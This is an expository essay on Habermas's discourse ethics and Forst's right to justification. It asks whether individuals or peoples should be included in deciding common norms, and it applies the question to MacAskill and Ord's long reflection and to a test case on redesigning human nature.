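# Discourse ethics and the right to justification as grounds for including every person

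## The question: should persons or peoples take part in deciding common values?

Discourse ethics is a theory in moral philosophy which holds that a moral norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in open argument. Custom, revelation or the judgement of a wise lawgiver is not enough. Karl-Otto Apel and Jürgen Habermas developed the theory in Germany from the 1970s onward. Later philosophers have drawn from it the claim that those who justify a common norm must include everyone it binds. On a rival view, whole peoples can take part as units and speak for their members.

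The philosopher and social theorist Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) held that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in discourse, meaning argument in which people try to settle a disputed claim by reasons alone, without force or deception. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, he wanted real people to conduct this argument together, whereas Immanuel Kant had given each individual a test to perform alone. Rainer Forst, a German philosopher in the same tradition, starts from a basic moral right to justification, which means that nobody may subject a person to norms or power that no one can adequately justify to that person. A critic who reviewed his book on the subject for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes this right as a qualified veto right, since a person can block a norm by objecting, but only if the objection is itself fair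 to others.

Seyla Benhabib, a Turkish-American political theorist, agrees that moral norms must hold for everyone but wants people to work them out with actual others, who have particular histories and needs. She calls this interactive universalism and rests it on two openly moral premises, universal respect and egalitarian reciprocity. John Rawls (1921–2002), the American author of *A Theory of Justice*, wrote about international relations in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), where the parties are peoples rather than persons and each people has one representative. Rawls accepts non-liberal peoples as equal members if they are what he calls decent, which means that they are peaceful, respect a short list of human rights and consult their members.

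The unit of inclusion could be the person or the people. If it is the person, one member's objection counts even when her community's leaders have agreed, whereas a people gives one answer and handles its internal disagreements itself. Traditions are often grouped with peoples, but they are distinct. Rawls's peoples have governments and territories, while Catholicism and Confucianism cross many borders, and a tradition may have no spokesman whom all its adherents accept. The choice of unit makes a practical difference when a community and its members disagree, or when the community has never asked them.

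### The long reflection

Questions about the agreement of all human beings usually stay abstract, because nobody brings all of humanity together to deliberate. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord have proposed something close to that, a "long reflection" in which humanity, once safe from catastrophe, would deliberate about its values before making irreversible choices. MacAskill coined the term, according to Human Progress' *Heinlein's Wager Against Nihilism*, and Ord included the idea in his book *The Precipice* (2020). The two founded the effective altruism movement, whose members try to find out by evidence and reasoning how to do the most good.

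In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris 2020), Ord said humanity should first reach existential security, his name for lasting protection against events that would destroy its long-term potential, such as extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. Humanity would then work out the best use of that potential, and only then act on the answer. He put the risk of an existential catastrophe this century at about one in six, so he treated security as the present task and left much of the reflection to later generations. The EA Forum's *Long reflection* page collects estimates of how long this reflection would last, which range from centuries to millions of years.

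One reason given for such a long delay is that some choices, especially settling other star systems, might be irreversible. The other is that people have often been confident in moral beliefs that their descendants found abominable. MacAskill's example is Aristotle, who thought hard about ethics and still defended slavery.

In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord named several questions for the agenda. How should humanity govern a growing number of planets? Should it have one unified future or many, and would the different civilisations need a constitution to keep them from destroying each other? If people could alter their bodies and their basic ways of being, should all humans still share certain qualities? Moral philosophy would be central to this work, but Ord also expects to need science, engineering, economics and political theory, because people must find out which futures are feasible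 as well as which are good.

*For A Deep Reflection* opens with a passage from *The Precipice* in which Ord writes that humanity would take its time to reflect on "what we truly desire". Who that "we" includes matters a good deal, and Ord and MacAskill have commented on it, mostly in interviews.

Ord's most direct statement, made to Fitch, was that many people would have other projects, but anyone who wished could join a public conversation. When Arden Koehler asked whether this would look like ordinary politics, including its tribalism, he agreed that the danger was real. As Wiblin and colleagues record, he wanted a consensus that people might still accept in a thousand years, not the point at which today's powers happen to stop fighting. If values proved irreconcilable, he would settle for the best compromise that people could achieve. He also remarked that the conversation had already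 started among moral philosophers, authors and public intellectuals, though he did not present this small and unusual group as a model of who should take part.

Ord's "humanity" also includes past and future people. He recommends asking what they and the living would do if they could all act together as a single agent, which he calls the perspective of humanity. He does not want people to reason this way all the time, since differences between people often matter too. But it leads him to criticize existing democracies because most of the people affected by today's decisions cannot vote, either because they are children or because they do not yet exist. In the interview with Fitch, he suggests appointing ombudspersons for future generations, perhaps with seats in the US Senate or the House of Lords and some way to hold them to account.

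In early interviews, MacAskill imagined perhaps ten billion people spending ten thousand years debating what is of value. He also considered a much simpler scheme, which would divide the universe's resources into ten billion equal shares, one for each living person, and let people trade. This scheme plainly treats the individual as the unit. He doubted that it was the best procedure, though, because if some moral view is correct, many of the shareholders might miss it. He wanted AI systems to supply arguments while humans kept the judgement about right and wrong, or at least gave it up only gradually.

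Both the goal and the name have since changed. In August 2025, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse started from the premise that few of the likely futures come near the best humanity could achieve, unless people make a serious joint effort to get there. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), they argued that this is no reason for despair. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because engineers aimed at flight. The question is then who will aim, and at what. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) asked how far future decision-makers will come to share an accurate morality. In case only some do, they also asked whether groups with very different moral views could get most of the way to a near-best future through compromise and trade. The parties to such a bargain are groups united by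 a moral outlook, which need not coincide with a nation or a religion.

MacAskill set out the larger revision in his January 2026 essay *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for*, which explains "viatopia", a term he had used more briefly elsewhere. (Superintelligence is artificial intelligence far beyond the best humans in every domain.) A viatopia is an intermediate stage from which a society is well placed to reach a future close to the best possible, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be like. The long reflection is now one proposal for what a viatopia might look like, and there may be others. MacAskill's provisional list of conditions includes keeping many futures possible, helping people reflect on their values, and organising collective deliberation so that better arguments win over time. He also asks for decision procedures that help people realise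 what they value, and for enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the arrangement. He does not specify whether the deliberators are individuals, states, peoples or some mixture of these.

In the essay, MacAskill borrows Rawls's idea of primary goods, which are things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. He proposes analogous "societal primary goods", which benefit a society whatever future its people are aiming at, such as scientific knowledge and low catastrophic risk. The beneficiary is now the society rather than the person. This may be only a convenient way of speaking, but a society can become richer and safer while some of its members have no say in its direction.

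MacAskill's later work includes a piece on a global convention to govern the intelligence explosion, a period of extremely rapid progress in AI. Forethought's *William MacAskill* page lists it under 26 January 2026. According to *Why Viatopia is Important*, he has also suggested that the members of a global constitutional convention could put off the major decisions by extending the convention repeatedly as they discovered more considerations to weigh. Somebody would have to decide whether a convention's delegates come from governments, peoples, religious bodies or individual voters.

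### Standing, voice and vote

"Taking part" is ambiguous. Suppose a town wants to close its only bridge for a year of repairs. A farmer lives on the far bank, outside the town's boundary, and sells her milk in the town market.

She has *standing* if the town owes her a justification for the closure that takes account of how it affects her. She has *voice* if she can come to the hearing, speak, object and get an answer. She has a *vote* if she shares in the decision itself. The town could write her a careful letter but hold no hearing, which would respect her standing but give her no voice. It could hear her out and then let only residents decide. It could also send her a ballot without any discussion, giving her a vote but hardly any voice. Her infant son has standing because the closure may cut him off from the doctor, but he cannot yet speak at a hearing or vote.

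By these definitions, a public conversation that people can choose to join gives them a voice but not a vote, since somebody must still decide afterwards which future to pursue. Ord's ombudspersons would give future people a voice by proxy, and also a vote by proxy if the ombudspersons held seats in a legislature.

Forst's critic in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises the related difficulty that it is unclear how a theory of collective decision follows from an individual right to justification. An authority could in principle enforce all such individual rights without any collective decision-making.

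The unit of inclusion need not be the same for owing reasons, hearing views and counting votes. The town might owe reasons to every farmer on the far bank, hear anyone who turns up, and give the farmers' village a single vote. A worldwide arrangement could likewise give each person standing while allocating votes by people.

### Moral questions and ethical questions

In everyday English, "moral" and "ethical" mean much the same, but Habermas gave them separate meanings in the early 1990s, and much of the later debate depends on the difference. *Moral* questions concern what everyone owes everyone, which he describes as justice, or what is equally in the interest of all. *Ethical* questions concern what a good life is, for me or for us, and a community answers them from values its members already share. A believer faces an ethical question when she decides whether to keep a religious fast,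 and a moral one when she considers whether she may force her neighbour to keep it.

Habermas acknowledged that, by his own later usage, "discourse ethics" is a theory of morality and that he should have renamed it.

Habermas allowed that people can treat many questions as either ethical or moral. But he ranked morality above ethics, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Ethical deliberation has to stay within what morality permits, and no ethical value can outweigh a valid moral norm. Benhabib, Thomas McCarthy and Hilary Putnam are among the critics who deny that he can sharply separate the two, because ideas of what is valuable enter his account of a valid moral norm. Charles Taylor and Martin Seel object to the ranking and give the good priority over the right. Forst is one of the few who defend the distinction.

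The long reflection includes both ethical and moral questions. MacAskill describes it as a debate on the nature of the good life, which in Habermas's vocabulary is an ethical discourse, here among ten billion people who do not share a way of life. A constitution to stop civilisations from destroying each other is a moral matter. Ord's question about altering human beings is both ethical and moral, because it concerns what sort of creature it is good to be and what the living may do to descendants who will inherit the result.

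### A test case: redesigning human nature

Suppose humanity is considering a single worldwide norm on whether people may redesign human nature by making heritable changes to bodies and minds that go beyond curing disease. The norm would either permit or forbid these changes everywhere, and it would bind every society, including those that took no part in deciding it.

One of these societies is religious, hierarchical and peaceful. Its laws protect life and personal property and forbid slavery. A council of jurists interprets the religious law and speaks for the society abroad, and only men with the proper training may sit on it. Before deciding an important matter, the council hears from recognised associations of families, trades and women, but it does not have to follow their advice.

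The jurist sits on the council and endorses the hierarchy. He believes that God entrusted the human form to human beings and that nobody has the authority to remake it, so he favours the draft that forbids redesigning it. He regards the council's answer as that of the whole society.

The woman shares his faith but rejects the hierarchy. She belongs to a recognised association and has unsuccessfully petitioned the council through it to admit women. She thinks some changes might be permissible, such as ones that would make childbirth less dangerous, and she denies that the council speaks for her on this or anything else.

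The man is a labourer in a distant district and belongs to no recognised association. Nobody has asked him what he thinks of the hierarchy or told him about the proposed norm. His opinion on either is unknown, and he may not have formed one.

If peoples take part in the deliberation, this society has one place, which the council fills, and the council will give the jurist's answer unless his colleagues overrule him. If persons take part, the jurist, the woman and the man each have a place. The jurist opposes redesign and the woman defends part of it, while the man would first have to learn that the question exists.

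## Habermas's discourse principle

Habermas (1998), in *Communicative Ethics*, held that a moral agreement depends on each person's own "yes" or "no", which nobody else can give for them. On that view, a council cannot settle a moral question on behalf of the people it governs. Habermas reached this position by studying what people do when they argue. According to AP's *Jürgen Habermas, Influential German Philosopher, Dies at 96* (2026), his thinking about language owed something to his childhood, when he had repeated operations for a cleft palate and struggled to make himself understood. He later described spoken language as "a layer of commonality without which we as individuals cannot exist".

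### What counts as discourse

For Habermas, discourse begins only when somebody disputes an arrangement and the people involved stop relying on it and give reasons for or against it. Most conversation, even between people who are cooperating, is not discourse in this sense. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, neighbours on a rural road talk, find that they all want the snow cleared, and agree to take turns, which Habermas calls communicative action. A wealthy recluse on the same road could get his snow cleared by hinting to the mayor that he might withhold a campaign donation, which Habermas calls strategic action. The neighbours would enter discourse if somebody disputed their arrangement, say because an elderly widow cannot shovel. They would then try to restore the broken agreement or replace it with a better one.

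Habermas sorted the rules of this kind of argument into three levels. The most basic are rules of logic, such as not contradicting oneself. Next come rules of honest dealing: speakers assert only what they believe, and when someone asks for a justification they either give one or explain why they will not. The remaining rules keep out force and inequality, and here Habermas borrowed from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces, they come to this:

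1. Anyone able to speak and act may take part.
2. Anyone may question any assertion, introduce any assertion, and express attitudes, desires and needs.
3. Nobody may use coercion, whether it works from outside or within a person's own mind, to stop a speaker from exercising these rights.

This list is only a sample, as Habermas never gave a complete one. In *Communicative Ethics* he singled out four conditions as the most important: nobody who could make a relevant contribution may be left out, everyone has an equal opportunity to contribute, the participants mean what they say, and they say yes or no only because of the better reasons.

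The first of these conditions is narrower than Alexy's first rule because it covers only people with something relevant to contribute. Somebody has to judge what is relevant. The neighbours may assume that a lodger has nothing useful to say about the snow rota, and she could correct them only if they let her speak.

No real argument fully meets the four conditions. Habermas regards them as assumptions people must make to take the result of an argument seriously, so anyone who discovers a violation has reason to doubt the result. The neighbours' agreement loses much of its authority once it comes out that the recluse paid two of them.

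### The two principles and their revisions

Habermas stated two principles, (D) and (U), and revised both of them.

| Principle | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| (D) | 1983: a norm can claim validity only if it has, or could have, the approval of everyone as participants in a practical discourse, that is, a discourse about what to do | 1992: an action norm is valid only if all possibly affected persons could agree to it as participants in rational discourse |
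| (U) | 1983: a norm is valid only if all affected can accept the effects that its general observance will foreseeably have on the satisfaction of everyone's interests, and prefer these to the effects of known alternatives | 1996: a norm is valid if and only if all concerned could jointly and freely accept the foreseeable effects of its general observance on each individual's interests and value-orientations |

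In 1983 (D) was the principle of discourse ethics. By 1992 Habermas had extended it to every norm of action, including laws, and called it the discourse principle. This wider version is neutral between morality and law. That makes it weaker as a moral principle, since someone can accept it without accepting any particular test for moral norms. (U) supplies the test, and Habermas came to see (U) as the application of (D) to morality. He had first tried to establish (U) and infer (D) from it, but later he started from (D).

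Habermas later strengthened (U). The first version gives a condition that every valid norm must meet, but leaves open whether a norm could meet it and still be invalid. The later version uses "if and only if", so any norm that meets the condition is valid. It also adds value-orientations to interests. A road through a burial ground might make every villager richer and still violate what some of them hold sacred, and the first version did not clearly cover that objection. Habermas wanted the addition to keep the worldviews of particular people and groups from being pushed aside. In return, he asked those people to be willing to revise how they describe themselves and others.

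### Kant's test and Habermas's

In the first formulation of his categorical imperative, Kant requires a person to act only on a maxim, or personal rule, that she can also will as a universal law. She can carry out this test alone. Suppose a man considers the norm that doctors must always tell a dying patient the truth. He would want to know and can will that everyone be told, so the norm passes. But a patient from a family where the eldest son receives such news and decides when to pass it on may object for reasons the man never thought of.

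Habermas thinks Kant's test, properly understood, already requires involving other people, because each person has to examine whether everyone, from his or her own perspective, could will the norm. Kant believed that imagination was enough for this. Habermas explains that Kant, as a child of the eighteenth century, thought unhistorically and overlooked the traditions in which people form their identities. Imagination may be enough when people live in much the same way and want much the same things, but otherwise they have to ask each other.

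Thomas McCarthy, whose summary Habermas adopted, described a shift from "what each can will without contradiction" to "what all can will in agreement". Kant's test is also about whether a maxim has a universal form, whereas (U) is about what would happen to people's interests if everyone followed the norm. Habermas took part of this idea from the American philosopher George Herbert Mead, who thought people learn to judge morally by putting themselves in the position of everyone involved.

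### From the rules of argument to a moral principle

A sceptic may ask why she should accept (U). Habermas originally answered that she is already committed to it because she argues. He proposed to derive (U) from the rules of discourse and a weak idea of what it means to justify a norm, two premises that do not look moral.

He found the rules using the idea of performative contradiction, which a person commits when what she says conflicts with what she must assume in order to say it. The standard example is G. E. Moore's "It is raining but I don't believe it". Both halves could be true, but nobody can sincerely assert them together. A chairwoman makes a similar mistake if she announces that her committee convinced everybody by locking the doubters out, because claiming to have convinced people implies that they were persuaded by reasons.

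In a 1973 paper, Karl-Otto Apel attempted an "ultimate" justification of a minimal ethics, arguing that its norms follow directly from the preconditions of communication. If he is right, even a sceptic accepts morality by arguing against it. *Discourse Ethics beyond Apel and Habermas* gives a more guarded version of the idea, on which anyone who argues should rationally want certain forms of mutual recognition to bind everyone involved in the argument. Habermas rejected Apel's stronger claim. He held that performative contradiction helps to identify the rules of discourse but does not justify them, and that no moral norm follows directly from those rules. The philosopher Christoph Lumer, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, believes that Habermas tried Apel's argument himself in a manuscript and then dropped it.

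Habermas's own argument, sketched in *Communicative Ethics*, is roughly as follows. If nobody with a relevant contribution is left out and all have equal rights to speak, only reasons that give equal weight to everyone's interests and values can influence the outcome. If there is also no deception or coercion, nothing except reasons can influence it. Because the participants take each other to be seeking agreement, they can accept a norm only jointly. A norm they accept under these conditions is therefore one whose effects everyone could jointly and freely accept, as (U) requires.

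The first step is a problem because an equal chance to state a reason does not give that reason equal weight. Geologists arguing about the age of a rock can meet all four conditions, yet nothing follows about their interests. Habermas could reply that his participants are debating a norm, and that the connection to interests comes from the second premise, about what it means to justify a norm. But if justifying a norm means showing everyone affected that it serves their interests equally, the premise already includes most of (U), and a sceptic who rejects (U) will reject the premise as well. If it means anything much weaker, (U) does not follow.

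Other critics had accused Habermas of arguing in a circle. He replied that the rules of argument are not moral rules. Open access to a discussion does not imply that norms bind everybody, and the ban on coercion covers the exchange of reasons, not how people treat each other elsewhere. A landlord could therefore debate rents honestly with his tenants and evict them the next day without contradicting anything he had to assume in the debate. This reply clears Habermas of circularity, but it widens this gap, because he has to find more of his theory's moral content outside the rules of argument.

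The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that none of Habermas's critics, and none of his followers except possibly William Rehg, thinks his derivation of (U) succeeds. Benhabib gave up (U) and kept (D). Finlayson (2000), in *Modernity and morality in Habermas's discourse ethics*, argued that the derivation is impossible, not just unfinished. Ndayambaje (2017), in *What Goes Wrong in Habermas’s Pragmatic Justification of (U)?*, regarded the presuppositions of argument as "fiduciary", roughly things that arguers take on trust, and concluded partly for this reason that Habermas had failed to justify (U).

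By 1996 Habermas was calling (U) a proposal that he had reached by abduction, or inference to the best explanation. A doctor who sees a rash and a fever may suspect measles because it explains the symptoms better than other illnesses do, even though they do not prove it. Habermas reasons in this way from a society whose members have lost their common outlook but still argue about right and wrong as if reasons could settle the matter. Unwilling to fight or merely bargain, they try to agree on what a good life is, but fail. They still share the practice of argument, and (U) is a rule by which they could continue it.

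This is a reasonable account of why people in that position might adopt (U), but it has less force for others, such as a community whose religious ethos still gives it a common outlook. Habermas conceded that (U) needs help from modernization theory, his account of how traditional societies become modern. But his moral theory, as Finlayson notes, would itself be good evidence for that account if the moral theory were true, so the two cannot give each other much independent support. The failure also matters because Habermas had looked to the derivation to dispel the charge of Eurocentrism.

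(D) is less affected by this. Since 1992, Habermas has treated it as a premise that states what it means to justify a norm impartially. Anyone who already believes that people owe such a justification to everyone a norm affects can use (D) without (U). Rejecting that belief may be a mistake, but Habermas has not shown that it involves a contradiction.

### Who has to agree, and how

(D) requires only that everyone *could* agree, and "could" has several possible meanings. On the most literal reading, the town that wants to close its bridge needs actual agreement, so everyone affected must discuss the closure and say yes. One spiteful ferryman could then block it, and no norm that affects people not yet born could ever pass. Alternatively, the town might need agreement under ideal conditions, meaning that everyone would say yes after an argument without pressure or deception. The ferryman's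 spite would no longer count, but somebody, probably the town council, would have to estimate how the ideal argument would have gone. The town might also rely on advocates for those who cannot attend, as when the doctor argues on behalf of the farmer's infant son.

Habermas's word "could" rules out a strict version of the first reading, but he also insisted that real people hold real discourses. These points are consistent if a norm's validity depends on what everyone could accept under good conditions, and real discourse is the best evidence of what they could accept. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets (D) in much this way. On its reading, a consensus reached in the right way is good evidence that a norm is valid but does not make it valid, and (D) is mainly useful for exposing invalid norms.

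Critics have long complained that Habermas idealised communication and ignored imbalances of power (NPR, *Acclaimed 20th century philosopher Jürgen Habermas dies at 96*, 2026). The complaint is fair against anyone who presents an ordinary meeting as a discourse. It is less damaging if people use the ideal to find fault with meetings, because imbalances of power are among the faults they would look for.

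McMahon (2000), in *Discourse and morality*, raises a different worry, about what it means to judge a norm together. He distinguishes two answers, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. In the weak version, each person judges independently which norm would satisfy the interests of all, and the separate judgements coincide. In the strong version, all those affected make one joint judgement. McMahon attributes the strong version to Habermas and considers it incoherent, because each participant would have to suspend her judgement until all the others had voted. Similarly, if twelve jurors each resolved to convict only if the other eleven did, none would have a reason to look at the evidence, and nobody could vote first. McMahon adds that if a norm is valid only while everyone endorses it, a person who departs from it makes it invalid, so the others can no longer tell her she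 is mistaken.

A defender of Habermas can answer the second point by distinguishing between breaking a norm and objecting to it. Someone who steals a bicycle has not, by doing so, argued against property. Even a sincere objection defeats a norm only if it would hold up in discussion, since (D) concerns what people could agree to. As for the first point, a participant can form a provisional opinion, put it forward and change it when she hears the others, as real jurors do. The joint judgement comes at the end and does not replace anyone's own.

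These replies seem right, but Habermas cannot accept them without giving something up. They treat agreement as a sign that a norm deserves acceptance. Habermas also says that agreement on a moral norm helps make it valid, whereas agreement on a factual claim only indicates that it is true. The more he relies on this constructive role, the more of McMahon's objection still applies.

The other difficulty is that nobody can hold a discussion with all the people a worldwide norm affects. Habermas therefore has to allow what philosophers call advocatory discourse, in which the participants imagine themselves in the positions of those who are absent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, in the extreme case, two people could speak for every human being, including the unborn. Kant's reasoner does nearly the same thing alone, so it is hard to see why Habermas's method should give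 anyone better moral knowledge than Kant's.

Part of the answer is that even two people can surprise each other, but the better reply is that an advocate's verdict is provisional. If the people she speaks for can speak, they may tell her that she got them wrong, and their answer then replaces hers. Parents choose a school for a small child on the same provisional basis, and they have less right to do so as the child grows up. Habermas recognised that a person sometimes has to judge alone, and said that the idea of discourse then places a greater burden of justification on her than Kant's test would, presumably because she has to anticipate the replies of others as well as consult her own will.

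This reply works only if absent people can later correct their advocate. People in a remote district could do so if someone asked them, but people born three centuries from now cannot, so for them the difference between Habermas and Kant does nearly disappear. The argument for real dialogue is therefore strongest for the living, and it gives their advocates a reason to ask them.

### Citizens and humanity

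In moral discourse "all" means everyone affected. In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), his main work on law and politics, Habermas proposed a principle of democracy that covers fewer people. A statute is legitimate only if it can win "the assent of all citizens" in a legislative process that proceeds by argument and is itself established by law. He derived this principle from (D) and the form of modern law, without using (U). Citizens may agree to a law for moral, ethical or practical reasons, or accept it as a fair compromise, so their consensus has more varied grounds than a moral one.

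The closure of the bridge affects the farmer on the far bank, so (D) includes her in moral discourse about whether it wrongs anyone, and she has a voice if that discourse actually takes place. But she is not a citizen of the town, so she has no vote and its bylaws do not need her assent. She still has some protection, because Habermas held that legitimate laws must not contradict valid moral norms, which rules out laws that plainly wrong outsiders.

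Human beings are not all citizens of one legal order, so nobody can simply apply the principle of democracy to humanity. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Habermas did not advocate a global democracy in any strong sense. He thought that democratic self-government needs some solidarity among citizens who share a history and institutions, so his plan for world institutions was limited. An argument for giving every human being a vote on humanity's future must rest on more than (D).

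In the test case of redesigning human nature, whether people may impose a worldwide norm on each other is a moral question, so (D) and (U) both apply. The council's answer does not settle the matter, because the jurist, the woman and the labourer must each be able to accept the norm. The jurist's religious belief about the human form is a value-orientation, so under (U) the others must consider it, though they need not share it. How far he may use it as an argument is a separate question. The woman can point out that a total ban would leave some women to die in childbirth when others could have prevented it, and the ban is valid only if she too could freely accept that. Nobody has forbidden the labourer to take part, but Alexy's first rule is of little use to him while he does not know about the discussion. An advocate may speak for him until somebody asks him, and his silence does not count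 as acceptance. Quite possibly neither draft would pass, because the woman would object to the ban and the jurist to the general permission. (D) does not supply a third draft, and having no norm would leave every society free to redesign its descendants, which is close to what the jurist was trying to prevent.

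## Forst's right to justification

The test case ended in deadlock because the woman and the jurist each had a sincere objection to one of the drafts. Forst would ask whether both objections deserve the same weight. He proposes two criteria, reciprocity and generality, for judging the reasons people give for and against a norm. Habermas began with the rules of argument, but in *The Right to Justification* (2012, German original 2007), Forst starts from the person who is owed a reason.

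Forst thinks philosophers of justice have paid too much attention to what people receive. A family may lose its house in a flood, or to an official who wants it for his cousin. The loss is the same, but only the official has done the family an injustice. Forst also rejects the idea of a giant machine that, correctly programmed, would distribute goods justly, because it would make people passive recipients of justice. For him, the victims of injustice are above all the people who do not "count" when others decide how to produce and distribute things, so it is possible to wrong people while making them rich.

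### From a moral claim to a right

Forst's argument begins with what people do when they make a moral claim and works back to what they must be able to offer in its support:

1. Whoever asserts a moral norm, for example that nobody may torture prisoners, claims that it binds everyone and that no one has a good reason to break it.
2. People who make a claim must be able to support it with the kind of reason it calls for. Forst calls this the principle of justification.
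3. A claim to bind everyone calls for reasons that hold for each person, including people who share no religion, state or way of life with the speaker.
4. A reason holds for each person only if nobody can reject it on grounds that are themselves reciprocal and general.
5. Each person the norm addresses therefore has a right to such reasons, and those who assert the norm or act on it have a duty to provide them.

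The principle of justification sets different standards for ethical and moral claims, a distinction Forst takes from Habermas. A believer can justify her own fast with values she shares with her church. If she wants a law that makes everyone fast, she claims authority over atheists as well, so reasons that satisfy her church are no longer enough.

This argument establishes obligations only for people who make moral claims, and a warlord who seizes a village's grain may not make any. If the villagers have a right to justification against him too, that right cannot depend on anything he has said.

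### A duty that needs no further reason

Forst thinks Habermas leaves a similar gap by denying that the rules of argument are moral duties. In *The Right to Justification*, he objects that people could then know how to justify their actions without knowing that they have to. Forst finds a kind of answer in *The Future of Human Nature*, where Habermas calls the assessment of morality as a whole an ethical judgement that belongs to the self-understanding of the species. But people's duty to justify their actions would then depend on who they want to be, and Forst thinks they have it regardless.

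Forst's own answer is that the duty to justify is itself a moral insight. He calls it a second-order insight because it is about owing other people a justification at all, whereas first-order insights are about which norms are right. People have it when they recognise someone as a human being, who can give and understand reasons and whom their actions can hurt. Forst draws here on Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks about pain. Someone who sees a neighbour in agony does not first form the opinion that the neighbour is not an automaton and then look for a reason to respond. According to Forst, Kant came close to this view but traced the duty to the dignity of one's own rational nature, while Forst thinks people owe it to each other.

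Forst does not expect to convert somebody who asks what she would gain by being moral. An answer in terms of gain might improve her behaviour, but it would leave out the person she owes something to. He argues similarly against the British philosopher Bernard Williams, who discussed a man who is brutal to his wife and has no motive, even on reflection, to treat her better. Williams would call the man brutal but would not say that he has a reason to change. Forst says the man does have a reason, because he could not justify his conduct to her.

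This fits the way people blame each other, since they tell a bully to stop without first asking what he desires. But the example will persuade only those who already think the husband owes his wife a justification. Forst gives up Habermas's hope of refuting the sceptic. His theory starts with more moral content than Habermas's, so it is easier to reject, but it does not depend on a derivation that fails.

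The right also belongs to people who cannot argue. In a 2016 article on basic rights, Forst wrote that nobody needs a "justification driver's licence" to have it. Infants and people with advanced dementia cannot demand reasons, but others must still treat them in ways that could be justified to them, based on the best account of their interests and needs. People keep the right even if they do not care about it or have committed horrendous crimes.

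### Reciprocity, generality and the veto

Reciprocity has two parts. *Reciprocity of content* means that nobody may claim something for herself that she refuses to others. *Reciprocity of reasons* means that nobody may assume that others share her values, interests or needs, claim to speak for their "true" interests, or appeal to a higher truth that they do not accept. *Generality* means that nobody may leave out anyone a norm affects, so the reasons for the norm must be reasons that all of those people could share.

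Suppose nine-tenths of the people in a province belong to one faith. They want a law that closes all other houses of worship and makes everyone observe the majority's holy days. The minority asks only to hold services in its own buildings.

If members of the majority would protest against such a law in the next province, where they are outnumbered, their demand fails reciprocity of content. A more consistent believer might say that the true faith should be law everywhere, and that he would want the law to correct him if he were ever in error. As he sees it, he asks for nothing that he denies to others. But his reason for the law is that his faith is true, which the minority does not accept, so the demand fails reciprocity of reasons. It would also fail generality if the legislators heard only from the majority's congregations.

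The minority's claim meets all these requirements. The minority asks for a freedom that it also grants to the majority, and nobody has to believe in its god to see why people want to worship in their own way. The majority may answer that heresy offends God, but this objection again depends on the majority's own doctrine. The majority would have a better objection if the minority rang its bells all night, because people of every faith need sleep.

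Forst gives each person a qualified veto, which works only if the objection is reciprocal and general. A simple veto would let the spiteful ferryman keep the bridge open forever, but his spite fails Forst's test because he would never let others obstruct him for the same reason. If the town compensated its own merchants for the closure and refused to compensate him, however, his objection would stand even if everyone else had voted for the plan.

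Forst prefers to ask whether people could *reject* a norm because this lets him judge disputes that never end in agreement. In the province, the minority's claim is valid even if the majority keeps objecting to the minority's services. An agreement can also be worthless, for instance if the minority gave up its freedom after being threatened. In *The Right to Justification* he adds that the test allows for acts beyond duty. Someone can reject a norm requiring everybody to give a kidney to a stranger and still reasonably decide to give one of her own.

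The idea of reasonable rejection comes from the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who holds that a moral norm must be one that nobody could reasonably reject. Forst keeps the formula but replaces "reasonably" with his two criteria, to state more exactly what makes a rejection reasonable. Scanlon would have to judge whether the consistent believer's objection to the minority's services is reasonable. Forst can answer more specifically that the believer is relying on a truth the others do not share.

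### What everyone can claim and what a society decides

Forst calls his theory constructivist because he thinks norms become valid by passing a test of justification, not by matching an independent order of values. However, he does not think people construct the principle of justification or the equal standing of persons. Construction presupposes both, and philosophers can only make explicit what people already rely on when they justify things to each other.

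Forst distinguishes two kinds of construction. *Moral constructivism* works out the rights that no one has good reason to deny anyone. *Political constructivism* concerns the form these rights take in a particular society, which its members must settle themselves. People's right to take part in governing their society is a moral matter. They may choose a parliament, councils or frequent referendums, but they may not abolish participation. Ordinary laws, such as those on shop hours, need not pass the strict test of reciprocity and generality as long as a fair procedure produces them. Forst's principles describe the minimum that members need in order to demand and contest justifications, not a blueprint for a perfect society.

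In Forst's moral constructivism, people owe moral reasons to every human being, whereas political construction requires people who live under common institutions or are setting them up. Forst allows that such institutions may cross borders. If an authority imposed a single norm on the whole world, everyone would be subject to it, and on his principles they could demand both a justification and a part in shaping it. This goes further than Habermas's principle of democracy, which refers to citizens, but it does not settle who belongs to which order, a question Forst expressly set aside in 2016.

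In the same article, Forst criticised Habermas for deriving basic rights from the discourse principle and the form of modern law, which Habermas accepts as the result of an irreversible history. He thinks this makes personal freedoms seem like a means to democratic lawmaking and gives basic rights two separate origins. Forst instead derives both personal freedom and political participation from the right to justification. Because he holds that people have this right before any legal order exists, his account has an advantage when the subject is humanity as a whole.

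Several critics responded to the article in the Netherlands Journal of Legal Philosophy. Laura Valentini asked why an imagined agreement among free and equal people should lead to more than a state duty to protect their important interests. Forst answered that the people themselves have the authority to decide what their rights are. A guardian who protected all their interests perfectly but gave them no part in the decision would still be denying them that authority.

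Valentini also argued that one cannot know what people would agree to without treating some of their interests as basic. Forst replied that interests have no moral weight until the people who have them count as equals. Both seem to be partly right. An infant's equal standing explains why others must care about her needs, but they cannot infer from it that she needs milk. Forst turns to interests and needs when he explains how to treat people who cannot argue, so he can hardly leave them out when he decides what rights contain.

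Stefan Rummens, who shares much of Forst's approach, doubted that the authority to run one's own life is the same as the authority to help make common rules. A hermit may care greatly about the first and not at all about the second. Forst answered that being an equal authority among others includes being the final judge of matters that do not concern them. Glen Newey was more sceptical and saw these as political questions for a sovereign power to decide. Forst did not deny that power and ideology pervade real debates, but he thought people need principles of justification to criticise them.

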